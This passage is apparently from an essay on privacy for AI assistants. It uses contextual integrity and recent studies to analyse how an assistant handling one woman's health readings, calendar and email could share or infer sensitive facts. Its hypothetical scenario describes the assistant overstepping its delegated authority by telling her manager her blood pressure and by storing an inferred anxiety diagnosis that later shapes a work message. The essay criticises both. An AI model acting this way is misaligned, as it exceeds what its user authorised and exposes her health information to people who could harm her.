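The case against begins with how much an assistant changes information flows. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways AI can alter them: it can collect new types of information, bring in third parties, act as a new kind of recipient, and follow new transmission rules. The woman's assistant does all four. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) argues that changing even one parameter creates a different flow, which needs its own justification.

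That principle is more workable if a new survey is needed only when a change affects the reason for the norm. Replacing the nurse with an assistant is such a change, because patients trust the nurse partly for a professional duty of confidence that the assistant's vendor lacks. Taken literally, the principle would also require a new survey for a new brand of cuff, which would make surveys almost useless.

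On this test, health norms are a better guide to what an assistant should not share than to what it may hold. The nurse may see the reading because of her duties, so her permission does not extend to the assistant. The rule against telling an employer depends on what the employer might do with the reading, so it applies to the assistant too.

### Recipient, channel or delegate

If we treat the assistant as only a channel, like the post, a description of the data flow need not mention it. The patient sends her readings, the nurse receives them, and the monitoring surveys apply almost directly. Treating the assistant this way is reasonable when it forwards a reading that the patient picked, but much less reasonable when it chooses the readings, summarises them and keeps a copy.

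If the assistant is a recipient, connecting the cuff to it already creates a flow that needs justification. Some philosophers doubt that software can receive information in the sense that matters most for privacy. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a system merely acquires information, from strong access, in which some subject perceives or understands it. They leave open whether an AI could have strong access, since that may depend on whether it can understand or be conscious. A designer can leave this open too, because an assistant with only weak access can still pass a reading to a person who will understand it, and an automated system can reject a job application without anyone reading it. The company behind the assistant is a recipient whether or not the assistant is one.

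If the assistant is a delegate, it acts for the woman much as a secretary would, and what matters is what she authorised. Each of the three roles implies a different account of the email about her blood pressure. If the assistant is a channel, she told her manager herself, which she was free to do. If it is a recipient, it broke a confidence, and if it is a delegate, it exceeded its instructions. The last account seems best because it explains why the assistant should not have told him even though she could have.

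In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delegation changes what people accept, apparently with the same 169 participants as CIDER. Some participants judged messages that a person would send, while others judged the same messages sent automatically by that person's AI agent. Delegation made people warier of disclosing names and other identifying details, but not of disclosure in general. In an exploratory analysis, this was true of people who imagined sharing their own information, which is the woman's position. A message from her own account always identifies her, so a survey about what people would tell a manager themselves may overstate what they would let an assistant say. However, the scenarios all began as breaches of privacy norms, so the effect may be smaller for routine messages.

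A delegate also needs limits on who can extend its authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes choosing a permitted recipient from adding a new one. If a user lets an agent send something to a partner's contact, a trusted directory can establish that the contact is Alice. A written request for wider access cannot grant that access, even if it is relevant to the task. Similarly, the assistant can use the clinic's directory to find out which nurse is on duty, but a manager does not become a permitted recipient of health data by asking about a missed call.

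People also expect a delegate to serve them and nobody else. Participants in the opening discussion of the 2026 symposium worried that the word "agent" obscures who is acting and in whose interest. An assistant whose vendor profits from keeping data also serves the vendor. The assistant's role can also change from one flow to the next, so an analyst has to determine it for each flow instead of once for the product.

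### Facts that nobody disclosed

Suppose the assistant notices that the woman's blood pressure is highest on mornings when she meets her manager, and that she has been sending emails at three in the morning. It infers that she may have an anxiety disorder. She allowed it to use her readings, calendar and email, but she never told anyone that she was anxious, and she may not be.

Nissenbaum discusses such inferences in her 2019 article on what she calls the data food chain, in which people derive higher-order data from lower-order data. She borrows a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. Another guest then says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who heard both remarks now knows that this guest is a murderer, though neither remark reveals it alone.

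The flow of a conclusion drawn from data needs its own evaluation, because being able to work something out does not justify passing it on. Nissenbaum therefore rejects the common assumption among companies that they may treat a conclusion in the same way as the data behind it. Under that assumption, an insurer that bought a fitness-tracking company might apply the tracker's privacy terms to its own predictions about a customer's heart. Nissenbaum does not hold that the norms for a heart condition automatically govern step counts, but evaluating the conclusion may give a reason to restrict the data behind it. The United States restricted the flow of Social Security numbers after their role in identity fraud became clear. Similarly, blood pressure readings may need more care if, combined with a calendar, they suggest a person's state of mind.

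In their November 2026 paper, KC and colleagues call a privacy harm compositional if each step was lawful, the harm depended on every step, and the whole chain broke the norms of the setting where the person first shared the information, with a real effect on that person. The woman's case could meet all three conditions. For example, the assistant remembers its guess about anxiety, and when she later asks it to draft a message about next month's schedule, the draft requests fewer "high-pressure" meetings. Her manager, who remembers the missed call, decides that she isn't coping and gives her project to a colleague.

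That draft contained no medical information, but it matches one of three typical failures listed in *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which describes a system for agents that handle mail, calendars and notes. In this failure, the agent omits the protected fact but gives the recipient enough context to deduce it. The system therefore has the agent simulate the consequences for each recipient before acting. This should help, although the assistant cannot know everything the manager knows.

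Compositional harm differs from a series of small errors because a reviewer who checked each step separately would find no fault. KC and colleagues consider the objection that European purpose-limitation rules already forbid reusing confidential health information for another task. They reply that a stated purpose such as "personalised assistance" is broad enough to cover the reuse. If they are right, a narrower stated purpose may be a remedy, because it would make the breach visible at a single step. Their hardest cases involve several companies, none of which has all the information. An assistant's vendor, however, has most of it until the message is sent, so it is best placed to review the whole sequence of steps.

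Monitoring surveys help little here because their questions mostly concern one kind of data at a time. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi presented a rare study of inferences at the symposium, a vignette survey of 598 people. Participants considered it more appropriate to share AI-generated information about a person's present than about their distant future. Bourgeus and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that a risk of heart disease may feel less serious than a fact about one's present weight. The two studies addressed different questions, and neither provides a firm rule for an inferred diagnosis.

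### One permission, many flows

The woman granted three permissions. An assistant can draw on three sources in seven combinations: any one of them, any two, or all three. If it can send information to five kinds of recipient for four kinds of purpose, there are 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 possible flows, more than she could have considered when she tapped "allow".

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, the result of a three-day workshop with thirty experts, explains why ordinary consent works poorly for agents. With ordinary consent, a person agrees to an action, and the consent ends once the action is done. But an agent booking a table may give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a reservation and try another, while the first restaurant keeps the address. If the user withdraws permission halfway through, other agents may continue to act on it.

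Asking before every step would not solve the problem, because people learn to click through prompts, as they did with cookie banners. The experts suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from its expected path, but they don't settle how large a departure should prompt a question. Asking before health data goes to a new recipient seems a good place to start, since the recipient mattered in every health experiment that varied it.

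### Five flows from one assistant

The woman is the data subject in all five of the flows below.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminder | The assistant | The woman | Which tablet is due | Her request for reminders |
| Summary for the clinician | The woman, through the assistant | Her nurse | Two weeks of readings and missed doses | Her approval, then medical confidence |
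| Note to the employer | The assistant, in her name | Her manager | A blood pressure reading, as the reason for a missed call | A general instruction to answer email |
| Training | The vendor, as keeper of her data | The vendor, as a developer of models | Conversations about her readings | A setting she has not changed |
| Inferred diagnosis | The assistant, using all three sources | The woman, and the assistant's memory | A possible anxiety disorder | No request |

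The verdicts are provisional, and the evidence for them differs in kind.

| Flow | Evidence that bears on it | Provisional verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication reminder | Interviews and trials with users of assistants | Appropriate where only she can see it | High |
| Summary for the clinician | Monitoring surveys, vignette experiments, professional norms | Appropriate once she has checked it | High |
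| Note to the employer | Norms of work and medicine; tests of what models leak | Inappropriate; "unavailable for personal reasons" would do | High |
| Training | Surveys and interviews about chatbots; the interests at stake | Inappropriate without a separate opt-in | Moderate |
| Inferred diagnosis | Mostly theory | Appropriate only as a tentative answer to a question about her health | Low |

The reminder is easy to judge because only the woman learns anything new from it. The main risk is where it appears. Goel and Gurevych remind agents, in a prompt designed to prevent leaks, that all invitees, including those outside the organisation, can see a calendar event's description. The assistant should therefore keep a reminder that names her tablets out of a shared work calendar.

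The monitoring surveys are most useful for judging the summary, which sends monitoring data to the recipient people favour. But if the assistant adds that the woman's readings rise before meetings, the nurse also receives information about work, which the surveys did not cover. This could be useful, but the woman should decide whether to include it. Checking the summary also lets her notice whether the assistant has left out an important reading.

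The high confidence about the note to the employer comes from settled norms of work and medicine rather than from the surveys. One exception is that her employer may need some health information if she wants her duties changed, but she should choose what to say. The same prompt by Goel and Gurevych describes messages to a manager as professional and minimal. That is a sensible instruction for software, but it is the researchers' own statement of the norm and not independent evidence for it.

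Training is harder to judge because the data may never leave the vendor. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded to add a parameter for use, partly because one company can obtain another's data by buying it. Training on the woman's conversations might help other patients, but she gains little herself. Register and colleagues also note that information is difficult to delete from a trained model. Tran and colleagues' respondents mostly disliked new uses of their chats, while some of Taheri and colleagues' participants accepted anonymous use for research. A separate opt-in for training would accommodate both groups.

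Whether the assistant should use the inferred diagnosis depends on what she asked. If she wants to know why her readings are high on Mondays, the pattern is a useful answer, provided the assistant does not present it as a diagnosis. The assistant should leave it out of a draft about next month's schedule. Storing it as a fact would be worse, because she may not know it is there and so could not correct it. Very little direct evidence exists on how people judge such inferences by their own assistants, so these conclusions could easily change.

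### A rule that asks only for consent

Suppose the only rule were that an assistant may do whatever its user has consented to. If connecting an account counts as consent to everything that follows, all five flows are allowed, including the note to the manager. If the user must agree to each flow specifically, the reminder and the summary are allowed, the note is allowed only if she approves it, and training requires asking her clearly. The stricter rule gives the same result as most of the verdicts above, so much of the practical dispute between consent and contextual integrity is about how specific consent has to be.

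Specific consent works least well for the inferred diagnosis. Nissenbaum's objection that people cannot understand everything they agree to is even stronger here, because some of the facts do not exist when they agree. When the woman connected her calendar, neither she nor the vendor could have described a link between her blood pressure and her Monday meetings.

The two approaches also differ when consent is specific and informed but the data flow is wrong for another reason. If her employer pays a bonus to staff who share their readings, she might agree knowing the full terms, and the consent rule would allow the sharing. An analyst using contextual integrity would ask what happens to colleagues who refuse, and whether some of them will stop measuring their blood pressure. Requiring consent can also be too strict. If she collapses at home, few people would want the assistant to wait for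 her permission before telling paramedics what medication she takes. She also cannot consent for others, and *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* points out that the people a user writes about become data subjects too.

Consent is easier to check than compliance with contextual norms, which matters if, as Diamantis fears, companies can pay for better arguments. A vendor could argue that training on health conversations serves the purposes of health care, but it would have more trouble claiming that it had asked for consent when it hadn't. It seems best to require specific consent for training and for sharing data outside the patient's care, except in emergencies, and to use contextual norms to further limit what anyone may ask the patient to accept.

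### Conditions for the design

An assistant that combines data across contexts should have separate permissions for using data in a task, remembering it, sharing it and training on it. The user should be able to change each permission without losing the others.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, built a system called FENCE that lets an assistant use information from protected categories to answer but keeps it out of long-term memory. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories, including health and career-sensitive information. FENCE protects all 15 by default, and users can change the selection.

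In a trial, 15 people found FENCE more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. They had all previously wanted an assistant to forget something, and each tried FENCE for only about an hour, so the result may not hold for other people or for everyday use. FENCE also excludes whole conversations, so a rule against remembering health information could stop the assistant from remembering an allergy that the user wants it to know about, unless the user makes an exception. The participant in Taheri and colleagues' study who could not define in advance when a fact would be relevant might also have trouble choosing categories. But setting a rule that can be revised later takes users less effort than making a decision about every message.

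When an assistant stores a fact in memory, it should also record where the fact came from. KC and colleagues recommend that a system retain the context in which a person provided information, check whether a later use fits that context, and block any transfer between contexts that has no independent justification. A system that retrieves memories only by their similarity to the current topic does not take any of these steps.

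An inferred fact has several origins, so it needs a rule of its own. A cautious default would let it go only to people who may receive every one of its sources:

```
blood pressure readings:   the woman, her nurse
calendar entries:          the woman, her colleagues
emails:                    the woman, her correspondents
inferred anxiety:          the woman
```

Under this default, neither the woman's manager nor her nurse would see the guess about anxiety, unless she chose to share it with the nurse. The default would not cover every case. In Gavison's story, the party guests were free to hear both remarks, but they still should not have reached the conclusion. Some inferences are more sensitive than any of their sources, and a system should withhold them even from people who could see all the data.

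Sharing health data with a new person should require fresh approval. For the most sensitive disclosures, the experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggest requiring users to authenticate themselves instead of just clicking "yes". When the woman withdraws a permission, the assistant should also delete what it inferred from the data. It can't recall an email that someone has already read, which is a good reason to put the strictest check before sending.

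Nissenbaum would put the burden on those who process the data to show that the results do no harm and meet people's expectations. The assistant's vendor would therefore have to justify combining her sources, even if she has permitted access to each. Some combinations are easy to justify. The assistant needs her calendar and perhaps her email to book an appointment with the nurse, but not her blood pressure. It could keep the readings in a separate store, or on her phone, and open them only for tasks that require them.
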